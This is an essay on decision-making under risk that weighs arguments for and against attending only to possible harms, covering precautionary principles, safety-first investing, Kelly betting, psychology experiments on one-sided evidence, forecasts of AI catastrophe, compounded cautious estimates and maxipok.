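Because probabilities are hard to work with, some philosophers have considered decision rules that don't use them. One is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that a New Yorker who followed this rule would turn down an excellent job in Chicago and take a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

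In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous, gave three conditions that make it reasonable: the chooser has good reason to distrust estimates of probability, she cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her, and the other options have outcomes she could hardly accept. He did not recommend it for choices like the one facing Harsanyi's New Yorker, who can look up how often planes crash and cares a good deal about the better job.

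Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), used Rawls's conditions to say when precaution is justified. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle by inventing a disaster. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions about the main environmental cases, and proposes a handful of practices from navigation that together match them better.

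A more basic dispute is whether any precautionary principle can be a rule for choosing among options. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such a rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, attacks three of Peterson's premises. Even if Boyer-Kassem is right, a coherent rule can still be a bad one in some circumstances, so something like Rawls's conditions would still be needed.

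Among the arguments from ruin, this one comes closest to justifying ignoring gains. If the chooser hardly cares about anything above the guaranteed minimum, she loses little by leaving it out. But she can't know that she hardly cares until she has some idea of what the gains are. For a country that can live decently without a new technology, maximin is plausible if the technology offers slightly cheaper goods and an unknown chance of catastrophe. But few would say the gain hardly matters if the technology offers an end to malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The people who will die of malaria without the technology also have no decent minimum.

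### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, went further than Rawls. According to Philopedia's summary, the rule in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility* is to give worst cases more weight than hoped-for benefits. One of his reasons was that evolution works in small steps, so its mistakes are survivable, whereas modern technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes. Another was that nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to prevent a terrible future, but not to reach a wonderful one.

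Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo's *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015) explains the idea as people recognising what is important when they see that it is at stake. This is a good reason to imagine disasters, and it doesn't conflict with studying benefits afterwards.

The rule is harder to defend as a way of forming beliefs. If an optimistic forecast and a pessimistic one rest on equally good evidence, the pessimistic one is no more likely to be true. Jonas could reply that he was advising people how to act. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

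He was right that a good outcome doesn't refute a warning, since people may have acted on it, but it doesn't vindicate the warning either. A needless warning and a successful one can look the same afterwards, and telling them apart requires estimating what would have happened without the precautions. If the precautions were needless, people gave up a benefit by mistake, and a society that never estimates such losses can't learn whether its warnings are too frequent.

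### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved other patients. A country that gives up nuclear power avoids meltdowns, but it may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

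His objection applies even to someone who cares only about survival. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance of ruin every year. A new technology would carry a one-time 5% chance of ruin but then lower the yearly risk to 0.1%. Without the technology, the civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving a century. With it, the chance is 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 86%. An analyst who studied only how the technology could fail would report the 5%, and the civilisation might refuse something that would more than double its chance of survival. Under maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, the civilisation should adopt the technology.

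The objection is weaker when the dangers are plainly unequal, though someone must examine both to know that they are. Delaying a new variety of corn may do harm, but it is unlikely to end civilisation, and Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm on that scale. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, provided people also consider what the precautions would sacrifice.

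### Two formal rules for avoiding ruin

Investors and gamblers have worked out exact rules for avoiding ruin, and those rules take good outcomes into account. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put safety first by minimising the chance that their return falls below some disastrous level. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) states his rule with the condition that expected final wealth must not be below the disaster level.

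An investor may know only a portfolio's mean return, m, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much returns vary. If m is above d, a general theorem about probability, Chebyshev's inequality, tells her that

P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² ÷ (m − d)².

Roy's investor makes the right-hand side as small as possible, so she chooses the portfolio whose mean is the most standard deviations above disaster.

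| Portfolio | Mean return | Standard deviation | Distance from a 10% loss | Upper limit on chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 6% | 2 standard deviations | 25% |
| Bold | 8% | 8% | 2.25 standard deviations | about 20% |

Roy's rule selects the bold portfolio. Its returns vary more, but their higher average keeps it further from disaster. An investor who looked only at how much returns vary would have chosen the cautious portfolio. The formula for an insurer's chance of ruin also includes gains, in the form of premiums.

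Roy's investor values a high return only as protection against disaster. A gambler who follows Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, wants to grow rich as well. Suppose she can repeatedly make an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 20% a bet, which is the most she can achieve, but she has more than a 99% chance of being broke within ten bets. Kelly recommended maximising the long-run rate of growth instead. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, that rate is

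G = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

G is largest when f is 0.2. If she stakes 20% of her wealth on each bet, it grows by about 2% a bet in the long run. If she stakes 40%, it slowly shrinks, even though every bet is in her favour.

If she staked everything (f = 1), a loss would leave her with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No prize is large enough to make up for that, so Kelly's rule excludes any bet with a chance of total ruin, much as Taleb and colleagues do. But the best of the remaining stakes depends on the prize. If a win paid two to one, the best stake would be 0.6 − 0.4 ÷ 2, or 40% of her money. Her chance of losing each bet is 40% at either payout, so the best stake cannot be worked out from that chance alone.

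Kelly described a gambler who ignores the posted odds and spreads all his money over every possible outcome in proportion to its probability, at odds that leave the bookmaker no profit. Some of his bets cancel others, and the amount he really has at risk still depends on the odds, so this case is not a counterexample.

Kelly also explained when his rule does not apply. If a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet with and he can't reinvest what he wins, he should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet next week. If a game stops after a fixed number of bets, Kelly wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. A society deciding once whether to accept a risk of ruin is closer to this last case. It can't stake 20% of its existence, and it has to decide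 what the possible gain is worth.

### What a limit on risk leaves open

Jonas's refusal to stake humanity, repeated exposure, and heavy tails all support a limit on the risk of ruin. But the limit alone gives no reason to prefer one project over another if both satisfy it. Under a limit of 0.1%, for example, a government could choose either a project with a benefit of 20 and a 0.05% chance of ruin or one with a benefit of 10,000 and a 0.06% chance.

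If the government always chose the project with the lower chance of ruin, it would give up even the largest gain for the smallest reduction in risk, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. If it compares expected values instead, the safer project is better only if ruin would be worse than a loss of about 100 million, because that project's benefit is 9,980 smaller and its risk of ruin is 0.01 percentage points lower. Extinction may well be that bad, in which case the government should choose the safer project, but it will have used the size of the benefit to reach that conclusion.

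The government may not need to know the size of the loss precisely. If ruin would be at least as bad as losing 100 million, reducing its risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth at least 10,000. If nobody can describe a plausible way for the riskier project to bring benefits of more than 1,000, the government can stop studying those benefits and choose the safer project. This is a numerical version of Rawls's condition that the gains hardly matter. When the gains have a heavy tail, the government has no such ceiling and must keep studying them.

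## The case against: one-sided attention distorts the overall judgment

Critics of downside-only attention can accept that an engineer should search for failures without thinking about benefits, and even that a government should limit the risk of ruin. But they say people are bad at turning the resulting one-sided study into an overall judgment. In their view, readers allow too little for what a report leaves out, writers come to believe the side they present, and cautious assumptions in the calculations can produce a risk estimate far higher than anyone believes.

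Much of this argument concerns how people behave, and psychologists and economists have tested it. Their experiments mostly support the critics, though many of the effects are modest and some of the results should worry optimists just as much.

### Readers who know they have heard one side

A careful reader can correct for selected evidence if she knows how the writer selected it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this when it should be easy.

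They gave students at San Jose State University short summaries of six legal cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted. Others read the background with only one side's arguments, or with none. All of them guessed how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. They also gave a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number.

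The experimenters told the students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and a reader could have guessed most of the missing arguments.

| What the student read | Average guess (votes out of 20) | Width of 90% range | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
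| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who had read only one side made guesses that favoured it. They had more reason to be unsure than students who had read both sides, so they should have given wider ranges, but their ranges were narrower by less than one vote.

Students who read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as those who read both sides. This seems to have been luck, since a one-sided source can improve a judgment that is already biased the other way. Students who read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by about 1.8 votes, and reading only the defendant's arguments lowered the average guess by the same amount.

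The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, but if the pattern holds, it is bad for policy, because good judgment matters most in decisions with strong arguments on both sides.

The students who read both sides had also voted, so Brenner and colleagues checked whether voting affected the guesses or the ranges, and found no reliable difference. They then had 203 students watch actors deliver four-minute closing speeches for two of the cases. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer guessed 12.6 votes on average, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer guessed 7.7, and those who saw both guessed 9.9. Again, students who heard only one side were more confident.

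The last experiment tested a remedy. Students at Stanford University read one side of each of the same two cases, and half of them had to say, before guessing, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The guesses of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 votes with it. On average, the students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Apparently they had just not thought much about the other side, rather than having a low opinion of it.

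Anyone who reads safety reports could use this remedy with little effort. Before deciding, an official could rate how strong she expects the best case for the benefits to be. But this would probably work less well for a new technology than for a drugstore, because the students could infer the missing arguments from a paragraph of background, while nobody can infer how many patients a medical AI system would help from a list of its failures.

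### Bad news about risk lowers the perceived benefit

A report that leaves out benefits often still changes the reader's opinion of them, as Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) found in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a paragraph about each technology. Depending on the group, the paragraphs described the risks as high, the risks as low, the benefits as high or the benefits as low. The experimenters told students who read about risks that the technologies also had benefits the text would not cover, and told students who read about benefits the same about risks. Everyone then rated the risks and benefits again.

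The paragraph on the low risk of nuclear power covered its safety record, the federal inspectors at every plant and the absence of injuries at Three Mile Island. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing about the value of the electricity.

Finucane and colleagues explain this by an "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people base their ratings of both risk and benefit on their overall feeling about a thing. If so, people should rely on the feeling more when they have little time to think. In another experiment, 54 Australian students rated 23 activities and technologies, some at their own pace and some with about five seconds for each rating. For most items, students who saw more risk also saw less benefit. The correlation between the two ratings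 averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it.

The paragraphs changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

A larger replication makes the average effect more credible. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read that a technology was risky lowered their rating of its benefit by about 1.0 point, and those who read that it was safe raised it by about 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered the perceived risk by about 0.6 points, but reading that they were low did not raise it. Information about risk therefore affected opinions of benefit more consistently than the reverse.

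Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. Some readers may have reasoned that a dangerous power station would spend more time shut down and so produce less. This would be a sensible inference, but a policymaker who makes it unknowingly may count the same bad news twice. Suppose she thinks a project has a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 50. A safety report convinces her that the loss is 70, which reduces the net value to 30. If the report also makes her feel that the benefit is only 75, the net value falls to 5, although she has received no evidence about the benefit.

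### What a list of failures leaves out

Safety analysts often use fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980) gives the figures from that experiment.

In one experiment, college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated the share of failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine, mischief and "all other problems". They attributed 7.8% of failures to other problems. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. They would have attributed 46.8% to other problems if they had allowed for the missing branches, but they attributed only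 14.0%.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did somewhat better. They attributed 6.0% of failures to other problems with the full tree and 21.5% with the incomplete tree, about half of the 44.1% required. They presumably knew that cars have ignition systems, but the diagram still influenced their answers.

Critics can reasonably worry that readers will also neglect benefits missing from a report. But in a follow-up to the experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree judged the car less likely to fail at all, so a careless safety team that misses several failure modes may make a system look safer than it is. Some of the effect may be reasonable, because a reader who trusts the person who drew a tree has some reason to think that it includes the main causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested the tree's credibility as one of three possible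 explanations, along with ambiguity and how easily the missing causes come to mind.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) predicts that people judge an event more likely when its description "unpacks" it into specific possibilities, and less likely when the description unpacks the alternatives. The experimental evidence they review confirms this. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky add in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that people usually give a combined event a lower probability than the total they give its parts.

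For example, someone might put the chance of a serious accident with an AI system at 5%. She might then say 3% each when asked about such accidents in hospitals, power grids and banks. If these accidents are mutually exclusive, her answers imply a total of at least 9%. She has contradicted herself, but it isn't clear which answer is wrong. The details may have reminded her of real dangers she had overlooked or made unlikely dangers feel likely.

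A report that divides failure into forty modes and gives success a single line may therefore make failure seem more likely than the evidence warrants. The size of this effect is uncertain. In the 1978 study, splitting one branch of the tree in two made that branch seem more important, but adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects.

Newspapers also select failures, reporting plane crashes but not safe landings. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers with official death statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. In related surveys, people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. The researchers note that public concern may also shape news coverage, so the comparison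 doesn't prove that newspapers caused the survey respondents' misjudgment.

Discussing a remote danger can itself make people more afraid of it, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The public initially praised the scientists who first raised its possible dangers for acting responsibly. As the debate went on, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and some turned on those scientists.

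### People who argue for one side come to believe it

A person whose job is to look for dangers may also change her mind about how common they are. It is hard to tell whether a role changes beliefs when people choose their roles, because they may already believe the position they argue for. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) avoided this problem by studying four international debating competitions, where debaters are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion.

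The 473 debaters came from 58 countries. They had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the motion and their side. Just before the debate, they estimated how likely it was that a relevant factual statement was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought that Europe's border-free area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. They could win money for accurate answers.

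At the start of the competitions, the groups that would later argue for and against the motions had the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped it. Their confidence in the case for the motion differed by 6 points. The groups also divided money between charities, one of which supported a cause related to the motion, and their choices did not reliably differ before the debate.

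Hearing the other side did not close the gap. After an hour of debate, it was about 5 points on the facts and 8 on confidence, although debaters could list more arguments for the other side. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no statistically significant effect. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but not about the strength of their side's case.

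These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies of people who have to persuade others. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen especially divisive topics, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects. The debating result is probably the better guide to skilled professionals, but it measures the effect of only 15 minutes in a role, so we can't infer from it the effect of ten years spent doing safety research or selling software.

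The bias arose partly because debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments on their own side and then failed to correct for this. It may therefore matter when people learn which side they are on. In a 1995 experiment on bargaining over a fictitious lawsuit, Linda Babcock and colleagues found that opponents disagreed less if they learned their side only after reading the evidence. A later replication found an effect about half as large. An organisation could likewise ask people for their estimates before assigning them to attack or defend a project.

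This need not undermine the case for division of labour. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an advocate has to search hard and show what she finds, and her private opinion of the whole question is irrelevant. Believing her side may even make her better at the job, since judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side. The problem arises when a decision-maker asks the advocate for a probability as well as evidence, as people often do with specialists in AI risk.

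### Specialists and forecasters on AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The participants spent months making forecasts, reading each other's arguments and revising their answers.

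The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so either group might give different answers now.

A critic could say that the specialists had persuaded themselves, but the debating experiment suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. A 7-point gap around 50% means one side's odds are about 1.3 times the other's. The specialists' odds of extinction from AI were about 8 times the superforecasters'. If a role multiplies the odds of a rare event by the same factor, which nobody has tested, 15 minutes of self-persuasion would explain only about an eighth of the gap between specialists and superforecasters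 on a logarithmic scale, though years in a role could have a larger effect.

Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so specialists would be unusually worried even if the work had no effect on their beliefs. Nuclear specialists in the tournament also put the chance of nuclear extinction much higher than the superforecasters did. Selection and self-persuasion could each explain that gap, but so could a habit among superforecasters of giving very low probabilities to events that have never happened.

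Specialists may also be more worried because they know more. In 2025 the institute reviewed the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. This counts against the idea that the specialists were simply more credulous, though someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people.

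In a follow-up study published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After about eight weeks of discussion and reading, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI had a substantial chance of causing some very bad outcome within a thousand years, so they disagreed partly about how soon it might happen.

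The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to inform policy. The gap between the two groups' estimates is large enough that an official would be unwise to rely on either one alone. But if she ignores both, she still has to act as though the risk had some size. She would do better to ask each group what evidence would change its estimate, and to check whether she would decide differently at 0.4% and at 3%. For a cheap precaution, she may well make the same choice at either figure.

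### Caution multiplied by caution

The biases in the experiments are unintended, but analysts also overstate risks deliberately, by choosing a high value for each quantity they are unsure of. Each value may be reasonable on its own, but combining them can produce a risk estimate that almost nobody would defend.

Suppose an analyst estimates the harm from a chemical by multiplying three uncertain factors: how much of it people encounter, how much their bodies absorb, and how harmful each absorbed unit is. She gives each factor a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The factor is then as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. To be cautious, she sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

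On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. If each logarithm has standard deviation σ, the three cautious choices place the total 3 × 1.645σ above the middle. But if the factors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only √3σ, because a high value of one factor will often coincide with a low value of another. The result is therefore

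3 × 1.645σ ÷ √3σ ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, or at about the 99.8th percentile. The analyst may think she has allowed a 5% chance of underestimating the harm, but she has allowed about 0.2%. To reach the 95th percentile overall, she should have set each factor at about its 83rd. With five factors at their 95th percentiles, the chance of underestimating would be about 0.01%.

Independence matters here. If the three factors always rose and fell together, the cautious product would be at the 95th percentile after all.

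A percentile doesn't show how large the overstatement is, because that depends on how uncertain each factor is. The table gives the harm as a multiple of its median.

| 95th percentile of each factor ÷ its median | Average harm | 95th percentile of harm | Product of the three cautious values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 19 | 54 | 1,000 |
| 100 | about 128,000 | about 2,900 | 1,000,000 |

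In the middle row, the cautious calculation is about 50 times the average. Someone estimating the harm from misuse of an AI system could overestimate it in the same way by multiplying cautious figures for the number of people who might try, the number of attempts each would make and the damage from each attempt. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much the caution raised it.

### Whether estimates should be cautious at all

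In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that cautious estimates distort regulators' priorities because the amount of hidden caution differs from one hazard to another. There is usually more of it in estimates for poorly understood hazards.

Suppose an agency can remove only one of two pollutants. The first is well understood and causes an expected 10 deaths a year, with a cautious estimate of 15. The second is poorly understood and causes an expected 2 deaths a year, with a cautious estimate of 40. If the agency compares cautious estimates, it will remove the second and can expect to save 2 lives a year instead of 10. This objection doesn't depend on the pollutants having any benefits, so even someone who cares only about preventing harm should accept it.

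Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report expected values and leave caution to the people who decide. Adam Finkel, an expert on environmental risk, replied to critics of this kind in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). He thought they had exaggerated how cautious official estimates were, because analysts also make assumptions that understate risk, such as ignoring people who are unusually susceptible to a chemical. He also defended some deliberate caution, arguing that failing to protect people can be worse than protecting them too much.

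The last row of the table also supports Finkel's point that when uncertainty is very wide, the distribution has a heavy tail, and its average can exceed even the 95th percentile. Neither the average nor the median is then automatically a moderate estimate. An official who finds a 95th-percentile estimate alarmist and asks for the average instead will receive a number more than 40 times as large. If she asks for the "most reasonable" value and receives the median, she will ignore nearly all of the expected harm.

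Nichols and Zeckhauser still have the better argument about how to report a risk. Finkel's reasons justify acting cautiously, but an official can do so only if she knows how much caution the analyst has already added. If the analyst adds a factor of 50 without saying so, and the official then adds another 10 because lives are at stake, the final figure is 500 times the best estimate, which neither intended. Stating the best estimate first and then adding a visible margin, as insurers do, avoids this and lets readers who disagree with the margin change it.

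### A worst case read as a forecast

Even an openly cautious figure can mislead people it wasn't meant for. In July 2009 the British government published planning assumptions for the new strain of swine flu. In the "reasonable worst case", 30% of the population would fall ill and between 0.1% and 0.35% of those would die. For a population of about 61 million, this meant roughly 19,000 to 65,000 deaths.

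The British government's worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths, a figure officials intended to help hospitals and other services prepare. Newspapers reported that the flu could kill that many people, and many readers took this as a prediction. The government reduced its worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. By the following spring, officials had counted 457 deaths in the United Kingdom.

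The low death toll does not show that the original figure was a mistake. A hospital needs to know how many patients it might have to treat, and planning for the most likely number would leave it unprepared about half the time. But the 65,000 figure assumed both a high infection rate and a high death rate, and most people heard it without a more likely figure for comparison. A parliamentary committee later urged the government to use the most probable scenario more when talking to the public.

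A worst-case estimate can be right for one decision and wrong for another. A hospital choosing how many ventilators to keep in reserve should look at bad cases. A government choosing whether to close schools for a year should also consider how likely those cases are and what children would lose. If it used the worst case as its forecast, it would overstate the benefit of closing schools.

AI assessments can have this problem too. A red team might report that, under the most favourable conditions, a model could help someone make a weapon. This finding is useful to engineers who design safeguards, but a legislator who reads it without the conditions may think the model will help most people who try.

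### Optimism and commercial pressure

Defenders of safety work reply to critics that most decisions about technology already lean towards going ahead, because people are optimistic and companies make money from selling products. A somewhat pessimistic safety team, they argue, would therefore bring the overall judgment closer to the truth.

There is good evidence of such optimism. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which most people thought they were better drivers than average and less likely than average to suffer harm from the products they used. Experts make related mistakes. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none did.

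An engineer whose range of estimates is too narrow can be wrong in either direction, so overconfidence is not quite the same as optimism. But in some of the examples, the error made systems look safer than they were. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had separated their electrical cables. Anyone who had treated the five systems as independent would have calculated a tiny chance of losing them all. Slovic and colleagues also report that engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams, even though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled.

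Organisations can also add pressure. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer, and a critic who had dismissed them because they were paid to imagine failures would have been badly wrong.

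This evidence is a strong reason to search harder for failures and to protect the people who find them, but a much weaker reason for those people to exaggerate. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 2%, a company says 0.5% and a safety group deliberately says 8%. An official who takes the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product, gets 2%. The two errors cancel, as they did for the students who read only the defendant's arguments. But if she already distrusts the company and has corrected its figure to 2%, averaging it with the group's 8% in the same way gives 4%. And once she discovers that the group inflates its estimates, she may discount its next warning even if it is accurate.

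Commercial optimism also varies widely between cases. It is probably strong for a chatbot that a company hopes to sell to millions of people, but it may be absent for an AI system that finds new uses for cheap, unpatented drugs, because nobody stands to make much money from them. In the second case, a safety group that doubles every risk estimate to offset commercial pressure would be correcting for optimism that doesn't exist, and patients could lose a treatment as a result.

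## Does the choice also change the good outcomes?

When an inflated risk estimate keeps a treatment from patients, the decision changes a good outcome as well as a bad one. People who defend looking only at the downside and people who criticize it disagree mainly about how often this happens. An analyst could rank designs A and B by expected loss alone because both brought the same benefit. Ignoring the upside will rarely lead people wrong if most important choices are like that, but it often will if safer options usually bring different benefits.

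Most of the careful work on this question concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The case for looking only at the downside should be strongest there, because so much is at stake.

### Maxipok

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should give overwhelming priority to reducing existential risk. He later proposed that people who want to do good impartially follow a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

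Someone who follows maxipok still values things that make an OK outcome more likely, such as a telescope that detects dangerous asteroids. But she treats all OK outcomes alike. If one action would lead to a decent future and another to a future twice as good, with the same risk of catastrophe, maxipok gives her no reason to prefer the better one.

### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against maxipok, although they share Bostrom's concern for the distant future. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which a person wastes the time or money that x would have taken. The comparison uses four quantities:

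- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if she does x.
- P_b is that probability if she does b.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if she does x and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- K_b is the expected value of the future if she does b and no existential catastrophe occurs.

If a catastrophic future is worth 0, the expected value of x is P_xK_x and that of the baseline is P_bK_b. The difference between them is

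(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

MacAskill and Assadi call (P_x − P_b)K_b the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. They call P_x(K_x − K_b) its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

A person who ignores the upside ranks actions by P alone. This is exactly right if K is the same for every option, because the trajectory impact is then zero, and nearly right if K varies much less than P. Expected value is P times K, so raising K by 1% is worth as much as raising P by 1% of its current level. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% could double the expected value of the future by removing the danger, and few improvements in K could add as much. If she thinks the chance is 1%, removing the danger would add only about 1%, and even a small change in K could matter more.

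The formula simplifies by valuing every existential catastrophe at 0. Painless extinction and a permanent, cruel dictatorship can both be existential catastrophes, but the dictatorship could be far worse. The formula would need another term to capture the value of making the dictatorship less cruel.

### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

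Let the value of a future without the world government be 1, provided humanity survives.

| Option | Chance of survival (P) | Value if humanity survives (K) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Someone who followed maxipok would form it and lower the expected value of the future by 0.04. It would be worth forming only if it lowered the value of civilisation by less than 1%, or if the risk it removed were above 5%.

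This result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the 1% risk instead returned every century, and a century's value counted only if humanity survived to the end of it, the expected total over ten centuries would be about 9.47 without the world government and 9.5 with it. The world government's advantage would grow over longer periods. A defender of maxipok could therefore accept the arithmetic and still think that real cases usually favour survival, because dangers tend to recur.

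### Futures that are either excellent or nearly worthless

Bostrom recognised that thinking in terms of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into two sharply separate groups, one very good and one very bad. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a condition called Dichotomy, which requires that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and that no action can move a future outside them. If differences within each cluster are also small compared with the gap between them, the only important thing anyone can do is move probability from the bad cluster to the good one, and trajectory impact is negligible.

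They examine three arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible, much as a planet's gravity pulls in whatever comes near enough. A civilisation that could achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

Growing wealth might cause this improvement. Suppose a person's satisfaction is log x + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. She cares very little about doing good, but each extra unit she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit she spends on others adds the same amount. She will spend the first 1,000 on herself and everything above that on others, so if she has a million, 99.9% of it goes to good causes.

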